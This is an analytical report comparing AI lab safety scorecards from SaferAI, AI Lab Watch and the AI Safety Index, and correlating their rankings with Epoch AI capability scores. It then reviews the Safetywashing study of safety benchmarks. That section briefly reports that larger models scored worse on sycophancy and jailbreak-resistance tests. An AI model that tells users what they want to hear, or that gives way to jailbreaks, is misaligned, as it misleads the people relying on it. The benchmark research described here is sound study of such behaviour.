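Five companies appear in SaferAI's paper, on AI Lab Watch and in the AI Safety Index. The table ranks the five against one another. For the index, it uses the December 2025 (winter) and July 2026 (summer) editions.

| Company | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, winter 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (34%) | 1 (27%) | 1 | 1 (C+) |
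| OpenAI | 2 (33%) | 3 (17%) | 2 | 2 (C) |
| Meta | 3 (21%) | 4 (5%) | 5 | 4 (D+) |
| Google DeepMind | 4 (20%) | 2 (21%) | 3 | 3 (C) |
| xAI | 5 (16%) | 5 (3%) | 4 | 5 (F) |

For five companies, Spearman's rank correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared gaps) / 120

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the same ranks in SaferAI's ratings and the winter index. Meta's ranks differ by two places, and Google DeepMind's and xAI's differ by one each. The squared differences of 4, 1 and 1 sum to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. By summer, Meta had overtaken xAI in the index. Only Meta's and Google DeepMind's ranks then differed from SaferAI's, by one place each, which raised the correlation to 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

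The apparent agreement could be due to chance, because five companies can be ranked in only 120 orders. A random order has about a 12% chance of matching SaferAI's at 0.7 or better (14 orders) and about a 4% chance of matching it at 0.9 or better (5 orders). The rise from 0.7 to 0.9 came from two companies swapping places in one index while SaferAI's figures stayed the same. The winter comparison is fairer because it is closer in time to the frameworks that SaferAI graded.

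The top two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, also account for most of the agreement. The order of the other three has a correlation of −0.5 with the winter index and 0.5 with the summer one. Two raters could easily show a high correlation across all five companies if they agreed only that Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of the rest.

AI Lab Watch correlates at 0.7 with SaferAI, 0.8 with the winter index and 0.9 with the summer index. Unlike them, it ranks Google DeepMind second and OpenAI third. Wan and colleagues also ranked Google above OpenAI. The evidence for placing OpenAI second is therefore much weaker than the evidence for placing Anthropic first.

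### Scope, weights and judgment

Scorecards can disagree because they cover different things, weight the same things differently, or judge the same evidence differently. Differences in coverage explain most of the disagreement about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead, while AI Lab Watch gave Google about four times Meta's score. Google was ahead in all seven of Stein-Perlman's categories, so no weighting of those categories could have put Meta ahead. Google's lead came mainly from the tests it had run and the safety research it had published, neither of which SaferAI's paper counts.

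The grades that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026 fit this explanation. Meta came closer to Google on its published framework than on most other things the panel examined. Google's framework grade was only one step higher than Meta's, but Google got a B− to Meta's D+ for information sharing and a C to Meta's D− for current harms.

Categories with similar names can differ in scope too. AI Lab Watch gave xAI 28% for sharing information on risks and Google DeepMind 13%, while the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D for information sharing and Google a B−. Stein-Perlman assessed whether companies share information about incidents, risks and capabilities. The institute's category also covers the instructions that companies build into their products, the voluntary codes they have signed and their stance on regulation. The grades are about a year apart, so xAI's conduct may also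 have changed.

Scorecards also differ in scope when companies say little about their security. AI Lab Watch gave extreme security 12% of the total weight and scored every company at 5% or less on it. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. SaferAI grades whatever a company's framework describes. A company with excellent but secret defences would therefore score badly with AI Lab Watch and SaferAI and gain nothing with the Future of Life Institute.

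Weights matter more when companies have uneven records. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 evidence sheets, which use SaferAI's criteria, Meta scored highest of the five companies on risk identification, at 33%, and risk analysis, at 36%, but lowest on governance, at 15% (*Risk Governance*, 2025). Meta could therefore rank near the top or the bottom, depending on whether a reviewer cared more about risk analysis or oversight. The index sets no fixed weights within a domain, so it leaves this choice to its reviewers.

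xAI's governance marks varied even more. It got 40% for decision-making, second only to Anthropic, partly because it had named people responsible for particular risks. It got 4% for having anyone to advise or challenge those people. Its total for governance was 23%, ahead of both Google and Meta. Whether naming a responsible person is worth much when nobody can overrule that person is a question the average can't answer.

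Differences in judgment are the hardest to isolate because raters rarely look at the same evidence on the same date. Between the July sheets and SaferAI's paper five months later, Meta's governance score stayed at 15% and Anthropic's went from 48% to 49%. Meta's scores fell from 33% to 23% for risk identification and from 36% to 27% for risk analysis. Some of that fall could come from stricter wording in the criteria, as with xAI's score for risk tolerance, and some from graders reading the same passages less generously.

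Seven experts graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, but the institute publishes only their average grades. A C could mean that every expert chose C, or that some chose B and others D. The unpublished grades are the best evidence of how much a company's place depends on the judgment of whoever graded it. Publishing their range, without names, would let the public see this.

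The economists Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon measured all three kinds of disagreement among six agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance conduct. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) reports correlations between pairs of agencies of 0.38 to 0.71. It attributes 56% of the divergence to measurement, meaning that agencies judged the same attribute differently, 38% to scope and 6% to weights. It also finds that an agency's overall view of a company affected the marks it gave that company in specific categories. AI scorecards seem to agree more closely, but they cover a handful of companies rather than hundreds, so the comparison is weak. The finding about overall views is probably more useful here, because Anthropic leads five of the six domains in the July 2026 index. That could mean that it is better in each of those five domains, or that reviewers who think well of it grade it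 generously throughout.

### Shared evidence and the companies at the top

Three scorecards rank Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker evidence because their makers did not work entirely independently. The Future of Life Institute took both criteria and evidence from SaferAI for its frameworks domain, although its own reviewers did the scoring. For existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, it started from Stein-Perlman's list of companies' safety research and added newer work. An omission in either source could therefore affect two scorecards.

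A rough test of how much this matters is to convert the published letter grades into grade points, with a C worth 2 and a B worth 3, and average only the other four domains. This gives Anthropic 2.83, OpenAI 2.25, Google DeepMind 2.18, Meta 1.15 and xAI 0.43. The order is the same as in the full index, so the borrowed material doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks to 0.07, which rounding in the letter grades could easily explain.

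Graders in every domain, including those four, rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute concedes that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered its survey in 2026 and took the top five places. xAI failed to answer for the first time and fell from fourth to seventh. The missing survey can't explain all of that drop, because reviewers also found large gaps in xAI's tests and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But answering the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators, and the answers give reviewers material that they don't have for other companies.

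The three scorecards' agreement about Anthropic is therefore good evidence that it publishes more of what the graders look for. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic takes more care, because an equally careful company that published less would rank lower on all three.

The index's current harms domain offers a partial check, since much of its evidence comes from safety benchmarks that outside groups designed. Anthropic leads there too, with a B−, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie on C. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rank below Meta in the overall index, but in this domain they each got a C− and Meta got a D−, although neither Chinese company has published a safety framework. The domain also covers privacy, past incidents and military use, and the Future of Life Institute calls benchmark performance a floor rather than a full picture of harm. Even so, Meta's overall lead over the two companies comes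 from the domains where a company's own documents count for more.

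## Whether higher-rated developers are closer to the capability frontier

In the latest edition of the AI Safety Index, higher-rated developers are closer to the capability frontier. In July 2026, the three companies with the highest safety scores also had the three most capable public models among the nine companies rated, and the correlation between the safety and capability rankings was 0.9. Much of that correlation comes from the difference between a leading group and the other companies. Within each group, safety rank predicts capability rank poorly. The overall correlation is also much lower on some other scorecards and with other sets of companies.

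### The nine companies rated in July 2026

The table pairs each company's score in the Future of Life Institute's index with the highest score Epoch AI gives to any model the company had released by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. In the index, a C is worth 2 and a B is worth 3. All nine companies have an Epoch score, so the table does not use Arena's leaderboard as a fallback.

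| Company | Safety score | Safety rank | Best public model | Epoch score | Capability rank | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | Muse Spark | 152.6 | 5 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 7 | 4 |
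| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 6 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | Grok 4.20 | 152.1 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.2 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 9 | 0 |

Spearman's formula for n companies is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where Σd² is the sum of the squared gaps. Here that sum is 12, so:

1 − (6 × 12) / (9 × 80) = 0.9

Only about one in a thousand random orderings would match the safety ranking this closely, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

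If the companies were ranked on capability at random, the chance that the three best rated of the nine would also be the three most capable is 1 in 84. This makes the match look a little more surprising than it is, because nobody fixed the size of the leading group before seeing the results. In about a quarter of random rankings, the leading groups match at some size from one to eight. Still, three is a natural cut-off on safety, because the institute itself describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the companies on top, and the gap of 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta is the widest between neighbours in the safety ranking.

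There was no such gap on capability. Google was only about one point ahead of Alibaba, and it was closer to Z.ai in seventh place than to OpenAI in first. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Google was about six months behind OpenAI and three months ahead of Z.ai. Epoch's 90% interval for Google's score (152.5 to 157.1) overlaps heavily with those for Alibaba (151.9 to 155.6) and Meta (150.7 to 156.6), so even Google's third place was uncertain. Two companies were clearly ahead on capability in June, and Google, which also had good safety grades, was at or near the top of the rest.

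### The six companies below the top three

With the top three removed and the other six ranked from 1 to 6, the squared gaps add up to 10:

1 − (6 × 10) / (6 × 35) = 0.71

About 7% of random orders would give a correlation at least that high. The result also depends heavily on Mistral, which came last on both lists. The correlation among the other five developers is 0.5.

Very small differences in the safety scores can also change the correlation. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87. If one reviewer had scored Alibaba slightly higher and the two had swapped places, the correlation among the six developers would have been 0.89.

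A better test is to keep the July safety scores and wait for new models. By 13 August, all of the six except Mistral had released a better one. Alibaba now led them with 156.4, followed by xAI with 156.2, DeepSeek and Meta with 155.2 each, Z.ai with 152.0 and Mistral with 142.5. DeepSeek was ahead of Meta by two hundredths of a point. The correlation among the six was then:

1 − (6 × 30) / (6 × 35) = 0.14

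Ten weeks of releases had removed nearly all of the correlation among the six developers behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though it would have been 0.37 if Meta had been two or three hundredths of a point better. Without Mistral, the correlation among the remaining five was −0.5, the opposite of the June figure. The correlation across all nine developers held up better, at 0.75, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still ahead of the other six.

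The models from Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta are too close together for their order to mean much. In August they were within 1.3 points of one another, or about a month of progress at the frontier. Any of these companies could lead the group for a few weeks after a release. The institute publishes safety scores roughly twice a year, so they can't track changes that fast, and there is no reason to think they should.

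### Earlier editions and the order at the top

The Future of Life Institute has ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third for safety in every edition of its ratings since July 2025, while the three companies' capability order has kept changing. The table gives the correlation between safety rating and capability rank for these three companies alone.

| Date | Safety order | Capability order | Correlation |
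|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | OpenAI 147.5, Google 145.8, Anthropic 143.0 | −0.5 |
| 30 November 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Google 153.1, OpenAI 150.3, Anthropic 150.0 | −1 |
| 3 June 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | OpenAI 161.7, Anthropic 157.7, Google 154.6 | 0.5 |

In November 2025 the safest-rated of the three was the least capable, although Anthropic and OpenAI were so close that their order could easily have been reversed. Six days after the June cut-off, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5, and the safety and capability rankings then matched exactly. A correlation based on three companies is never strong evidence, but this one went from −1 to 1 within seven months while one of the two rankings didn't change, which is good evidence that safety rank doesn't predict capability rank within the leading group.

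Whether these three were the most capable companies also depended on the date. At the start of July 2025 they were, with DeepSeek one point behind Anthropic. Grok 4, released on 9 July, scored 146.9 and put xAI second, ahead of Google and Anthropic. Google was still behind xAI at the start of November and regained its place with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. In the December 2025 edition, the top-rated companies therefore match the most capable ones if the comparison includes models released by the end of November, but not if it stops at the start of that month.

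The Future of Life Institute rated eight companies in that edition. At the end of November, the five below the top three had these Epoch scores: xAI 146.9, DeepSeek 145.0, Alibaba 144.8, Z.ai 141.3 and Meta 133.0. On safety, xAI came fourth, Meta sixth and Alibaba eighth. Z.ai and DeepSeek each got a D and took fifth and seventh place between them. The correlation for all eight companies is 0.71 if Z.ai was fifth and 0.81 if DeepSeek was. Both figures are lower than in July 2026 but still fairly high.

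Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* contains earlier estimates for the same models, which serve as a check. It also ranks Google first, OpenAI second and Anthropic third, and it has xAI fourth. But it puts Alibaba slightly ahead of DeepSeek, while the newer data puts DeepSeek ahead. The two companies' models hadn't changed, but Epoch AI refits all its scores together whenever new results come in, so even an old model's score can shift slightly.

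July 2025 is the earliest possible starting point for a full comparison, but it isn't a good one because Epoch AI has no score for any Z.ai model released between mid-2023 and September 2025.

The editions are better understood as one repeated observation than as separate confirmations. The chance of a matching top three was 1 in 84 in July 2026 and 1 in 56 among the eight companies in December 2025. Multiplying them would give about 1 in 4,700, but that would be right only if the rankings were independent. Of the 37 indicators in July, 35 came from the December edition, the review panel was largely the same, and so were eight of the nine companies. A company with a whistleblowing policy and a safety research team in December will usually still have both in July, along with its chips, money and engineers. If the top three matched by coincidence in December, the coincidence would carry over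 to July.

### How the choice of companies changes the result

The institute picks companies partly by their place on Arena's leaderboard. This creates range restriction, a distortion of a correlation that occurs when the sample was chosen by one of the two things being compared. For instance, height predicts who scores most much less well in a professional basketball league than in a game among strangers, because the league has already selected tall people.

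Range restriction usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is in the wider population, and there is some sign of this among the nine developers. Two of them are in the index for reasons other than current capability. DeepSeek had no model among the ten best when the institute made its selection, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in advanced AI. Mistral is the only European company, and the institute requires at least one. These two came last on both lists. The correlation among the other seven is 0.79, so these two account for some of the strong result.

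Adding another fifty weak developers could strengthen the correlation further or weaken it. Most small developers publish little about severe risks and would probably get low safety scores, which would strengthen it. But IBM came first on the Foundation Model Transparency Index without a leading model, and G42 came third in SaferAI's ratings. A few dozen companies like those would weaken the correlation.

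SaferAI's ratings of twelve companies bear on this question because SaferAI chose the companies for having published a safety framework, not for their models. Epoch AI has capability scores for eight of them. At the end of November 2025, just before Stelling and colleagues published their ratings, the order from most to least capable was Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. The last three scores are for 2024 models, so they may understate those companies' capabilities at that date. G42, Magic, Naver and Cohere have no Epoch score. None of them is known for a frontier model, so the calculation below ties them for last, giving each the average of places 9 to 12. It breaks ties in SaferAI's rounded scores using the averages of the four dimensions, which put Microsoft just ahead of Amazon and xAI just ahead of NVIDIA.

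| Companies included | Number | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's twelve, without G42 | 11 | 0.86 |
| SaferAI's twelve | 12 | 0.66 |
| The twelve, plus DeepSeek and Alibaba at zero | 14 | 0.38 |
| The same, plus Z.ai and Mistral at zero | 16 | 0.21 |

Ties make the simple formula slightly inaccurate, but by no more than about 0.01 here.

Including G42 lowers the correlation from 0.86 to 0.66. The squared gap between its two ranks is 56, out of a total of 97 for all twelve companies. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and G42's position suggests that a company can get a high framework score without having a frontier model.

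The larger drop comes from including companies that SaferAI doesn't rate because they have no framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba both had better models than Meta, Microsoft or Amazon in November 2025, but would score zero on every criterion under SaferAI's method. Including those zeros lowers the correlation from 0.66 to 0.38. Adding Z.ai and Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments and also have no framework, lowers it to 0.21. The apparent link between good frameworks and good models therefore partly reflects which companies published a framework at all.

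The zeros are accurate as scores for published frameworks but harsh as scores for safety. The Future of Life Institute reports that Alibaba did better than expected on safety benchmarks and has separate safety teams for its models and for company-wide security. The institute also briefed its reviewers on Chinese law so that they would read the Chinese companies' evidence in that context. Epoch AI suspects that its index overstates the capability of open-weight models, including DeepSeek's. Adjusting for the harsh zeros and this possible bias would raise the correlation, though probably not back to 0.66, because the Chinese companies led Microsoft and Amazon by more than 10 points.

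The correlation with capability is weaker still for AI Lab Watch's seven scores, at 0.35 on 13 July 2025. Anthropic ranked first on safety but fourth on capability, while xAI was nearly tied with Microsoft for fifth on safety but ranked second on capability. Much of the weakness is due to Grok 4, which xAI had released four days earlier. With xAI's previous best model in its place, the correlation would have been 0.58.

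The closest published analysis appears to be Stelling and colleagues' comparison of what they call the frontier five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) with the other seven companies. They were mainly interested in what the five could learn from the seven, but their scores also allow a simple test. The five placed first, second, fourth, fifth and eighth. If the twelve companies had been ranked at random, five chosen in advance would have done this well or better about 2% of the time. This approach avoids ranking companies whose models nobody has measured, but membership of the five is an imperfect guide to capability. Meta's best model was then 20 points behind Google's, so Meta's place among the five must have owed more to its size and earlier work than to its capabilities that autumn.

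### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI both released better models between the last two editions, but their safety ranks moved in opposite directions. In November 2025, Meta's best model on Epoch's scale was still Llama 4 Maverick, released that April. It scored 133.0, more than eight points below the best model from any of the other seven rated companies. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 152.6. Over the same period, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth on safety, with a fuller safety framework and rewards for people who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe.

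xAI became more capable and worse rated. Its best score rose from 146.9 to 152.1 between the two editions, and to 156.2 by August, while it fell from fourth place to seventh on safety. Among SaferAI's twelve companies, xAI was fourth on capability but only eighth on framework quality. Google had an equally large gap, at first and fifth. Anyone who wants an example of a developer near the frontier with little to show on safety would do best to start with xAI. But its capability is roughly that of Alibaba and Meta, several months behind the leaders, and a strict reading of "frontier" would leave all three out.

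Another way to examine the question is to follow the same developers over time. All eight companies in the December 2025 edition had a better model by June 2026, with capability gains ranging from 1.6 points for Google to 19.5 for Meta. Only Meta's grade rose. Anthropic, Google and Alibaba kept the same letter grade, while Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and OpenAI received lower ones, although OpenAI had gained more than 11 points on capability.

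| Company | Change in Epoch score | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | +19.5 | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | +11.4 | C+ | C |
| Z.ai | +9.6 | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | +8.8 | D− | D− |
| Anthropic | +7.8 | C+ | C+ |
| xAI | +5.2 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | +4.3 | D | F |
| Google DeepMind | +1.6 | C | C |

xAI and DeepSeek gained relatively little capability and fell to an F, which hints at a pattern, but Google gained the least and kept its grade. The institute also added two indicators on incidents and military use and one new reviewer for the July edition, and either change could have lowered some grades. The table shows that a developer's safety grade does not rise more or less automatically as its models improve. Grades and capability are associated across companies at a given time, but not within most companies from one edition to the next.

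### Capability standings in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI share the lead. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous high. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models top the index. It also describes trying them and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work, where none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

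Google is again close to Anthropic and OpenAI in capability. In mid-August its best public model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1, more than five points behind Anthropic and less than one point ahead of Alibaba. It was also just behind Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 157.3. The Future of Life Institute doesn't rate Moonshot, so for a time the three companies with the best safety ratings were the three most capable of those rated, but not the three most capable in the world. Google then released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166, compared with 169 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and describe this as Google's closest approach to the frontier since February.

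Other measures rank Google differently. In late October, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests* (Linford, 2026) reported that another new Google model had come first on a revised index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which had made 60% of its tests private. A month later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues judged Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but still overrated.

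xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers were five to eight months behind the leaders in mid-August. Epoch's scores for xAI (156.2) and Alibaba (156.4) were about what OpenAI had reached in early February, and those for DeepSeek and Meta (155.2 each) were about what it had reached in December 2025. Moonshot was a little closer. Z.ai was further back, with 152.0. Since then the frontier has moved by more than 11 points, so a company that stood at 156 in August would need about 168 now just to stay as far behind as it was.

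Z.ai looks much stronger on hacking, an ability that safety frameworks are supposed to cover. Mantell and Stewart report that its GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on Epoch's separate index for cyber capability. It scores 160, against 171 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Z.ai had no published safety framework in July.

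The July safety ratings therefore closely match the autumn capability order at the top. Anthropic and OpenAI are first and second on safety and share the lead on capability, and Google is third on both. But which of the first two leads on capability depends on the skill. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. By 23 October, GPT-6 Astra's overall score had risen to 169 and Claude Fable 5.1's to 166. These changes of two or three points, which came from new test results, are as large as most of the gaps that decide who is first.

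### Public models and unreleased ones

All of these rankings use models that are or were available to the public. These are the wrong models for judging which company has the most capable system, because they exclude unreleased systems, and the resulting error may differ between companies.

Leaving out a restricted model can change which developer ranks first in capability. Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's cyber index in April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 162, but the table for 3 June omits it and puts OpenAI first. If Mythos Preview was also ahead in general ability, then Anthropic, which has the best safety rating, was already first in capability rather than second. The correlation for the nine companies would rise only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.92.

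More recently, Linford reported on 7 November 2026, in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. That model may have been Fable 5.2, which came out two days later. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September, about two weeks before everyone else. Governments can also change which models are publicly available. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June, and that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

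A company can use a strong model internally for months, and some of the risk begins with that use. The institute recommends that OpenAI assess the dangers of internal use before deploying a model widely within the company. Its survey includes three questions on internal deployment, but it has no indicator of how capable a company's internal models are.

The likely direction of the error depends on why companies wait to release their models. Suppose two developers finish equally good models on the same day. One spends three months on safety tests before release and the other spends one. At 14 points a year, the slower company will seem about 2.3 points less capable for as long as both keep to these schedules. In June 2026, a difference of that size would have moved Google from third place to fifth. If highly rated companies test for longer, public rankings understate their capability, and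 the true correlation between safety ratings and capability is stronger than the measured one. But a company may also delay release because it is short of chips or is using the model to build the next one. In that case, a low-rated developer could be closer to the frontier than outsiders know.

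## Why ratings and capability may rise together

The correlation of 0.9 between safety rank and capability rank in July 2026 has several possible explanations. Companies with more money may be able to pay for both strong models and safety teams. Stronger models may trigger more tests and legal duties. Graders may have taken their criteria from documents that the leading companies wrote first. Careful companies may attract the engineers and customers who put them ahead. Capable models may also do better on safety tests. These explanations imply different patterns, and the ratings alone are enough to test some of them.

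### Money, staff and access to strong models

A company that can pay for a frontier model can also pay people to test it, write its safety framework and answer questionnaires. Money isn't the whole explanation, though, because the richest companies don't have the best ratings. NVIDIA was the most valuable company in the world when SaferAI gave it 16%. Microsoft and Amazon each got 18%, about half of Anthropic's score. Google has ranked below Anthropic and OpenAI, both much smaller companies, in every edition of the AI Safety Index since July 2025. xAI could certainly have afforded a meaningful safety team, but reviewers for the latest edition found no evidence of one.

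A developer may still need money to get a good rating, even if money alone isn't enough, at least where graders look beyond documents. G42 came third in SaferAI's ratings with an outside adviser's help, so a good framework doesn't have to cost much. But running a large programme of tests and publishing safety research costs far more.

Strong models also help with safety research. Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have both argued since 2023 that safety work benefits from access to the most capable systems. On AI Lab Watch, Anthropic earned about 9.5 of its 27 points in the research category, and Google DeepMind earned 8 of its 21. A developer far behind the frontier would find some of those points harder to earn, although plenty of safety research uses small or old models.

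### Tests and legal duties that grow with the model

Safety frameworks use capability thresholds, so a stronger model triggers more tests and needs more safeguards. A developer whose model can't help with a biological weapon has less to report than one whose model nearly can. If this drove the ratings, a company's grade should tend to rise as its models improve, but OpenAI's grade fell between the last two editions of the index while its models improved a great deal.

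Legal duties also increase with computing power and, in some places, revenue. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a framework, apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended to follow California's law, uses much the same thresholds, but its duties don't begin until January 2027. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice is for developers of models with "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10²⁵ operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. Because none of these thresholds measures capability directly, a company with an unusually efficient model could be near the frontier and have fewer duties than a less capable rival.

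Law can't be the original cause of the pattern, because the Future of Life Institute already ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as its top three in July 2025, a month before the EU's duties for these models began and six months before California's law took effect. Legal coverage doesn't match the grades very well either. Mistral signed the EU code and came last in July 2026. xAI signed the code's safety chapter and is probably large enough for California's full requirements, yet it dropped from a D to an F. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 and was the only company whose grade rose.

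The laws could help preserve the correlation from now on, because Californian law prohibits large developers, but not small ones, from withdrawing their frameworks.

### Criteria that resemble the leaders' own documents

Graders may draw their criteria from early safety documents, many of which frontier companies wrote. In the 2023 exercise, three of Anthropic's rivals lost points mainly for having no policy on how safeguards would grow with capability. Anthropic had published such a policy the month before the UK government released its list of practices. The government may have reached the same idea independently, but a company is still likely to score well on criteria that resemble its own policy.

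The influence of early documents seems real but too small to explain why the same companies keep coming first. If it were the main explanation, the leaders' advantage should shrink when the criteria come from outside the industry. SaferAI took its criteria largely from other industries, and Anthropic and OpenAI still came well ahead of everyone else, although Google DeepMind fell to fifth. The advantage should also shrink on tests of the models themselves, which require no documents, but the results there are mixed. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms despite having no framework, though Anthropic did best.

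### Talent and customers

A good safety record could also help a company build more capable models. Engineers who worry about AI may prefer to work for such a company, and banks may prefer to buy from it. The company would then have better staff and more revenue to build its next model.

On this account, a good safety rating should come before a gain in capability. The December 2025 ratings and the following six months of model releases allow a rough test. For the eight companies rated, the correlation between safety rank in December and capability gained by June was −0.07 if Z.ai was fifth on safety and DeepSeek seventh, and −0.26 if those places were swapped. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places on safety and came fifth, second and last, respectively, on capability gained.

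This is only weak evidence against the explanation. New staff may take more than six months to affect a model, and a company that starts far behind, as Meta did, has more room to gain. Still, nothing in the ratings so far suggests that a good safety grade leads to faster progress.

### The *Safetywashing* study

More capable models could also earn higher safety scores even if nobody had worked on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on then-current models in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

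They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores varied widely. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the 12 scores along which the models differed most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

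Here each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each w is the weight the analysis gives that benchmark. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores across the twelve capability benchmarks, because a model that did well on one usually did well on the others.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing scores where needed so that higher always meant safer. They calculated the rank correlation between each safety ranking and the capability ranking, and treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68.

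| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a grader prefers | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 0.62 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less social bias | 0.29 |
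| Calibration error | States confidence that matches its accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Seeks less power and does less harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks mostly measured capability. High correlations with capability tend to come from tests of what a model knows. Larger models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, but worse on the sycophancy test, which measures what a model does when a user would prefer a wrong answer. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction between knowledge and behaviour without measuring the correlation, because plausible arguments about what a benchmark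 tests had often turned out to be wrong. For example, researchers had used Chatbot Arena votes to measure alignment with human preferences, while the Future of Life Institute uses them to find the most capable companies.

Calibration is the clearest example of how the choice of metric can turn capability into apparent safety. One model says it is 90% sure and is right 90% of the time. Another says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Both judge their own reliability perfectly. A common metric called the Brier score adds a calibration error, which is zero for both, to a second term:

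accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

That term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated even though it is only more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for calibration error alone.

Developers had made this kind of mistake in their own reports. BBQ, a test for social bias, has one set of questions whose text contains the answer and another where the right answer is that it can't be determined. Scores on the first set correlated with capability at 0.77, and scores on the second at −0.37. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind presented results from the first set as evidence of safety, although BBQ includes that set only to check reading comprehension.

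### Objections and later studies

A benchmark can correlate with capability and still measure a valuable property. A model that gives fewer false answers is a safer medical adviser, even if it improved only because it became more capable. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties matter, but argue that researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models alone won't solve. This is a reasonable way to choose research topics. Such benchmarks pose a different problem for ratings, because a good score is evidence about the model but little evidence of how careful its developer was.

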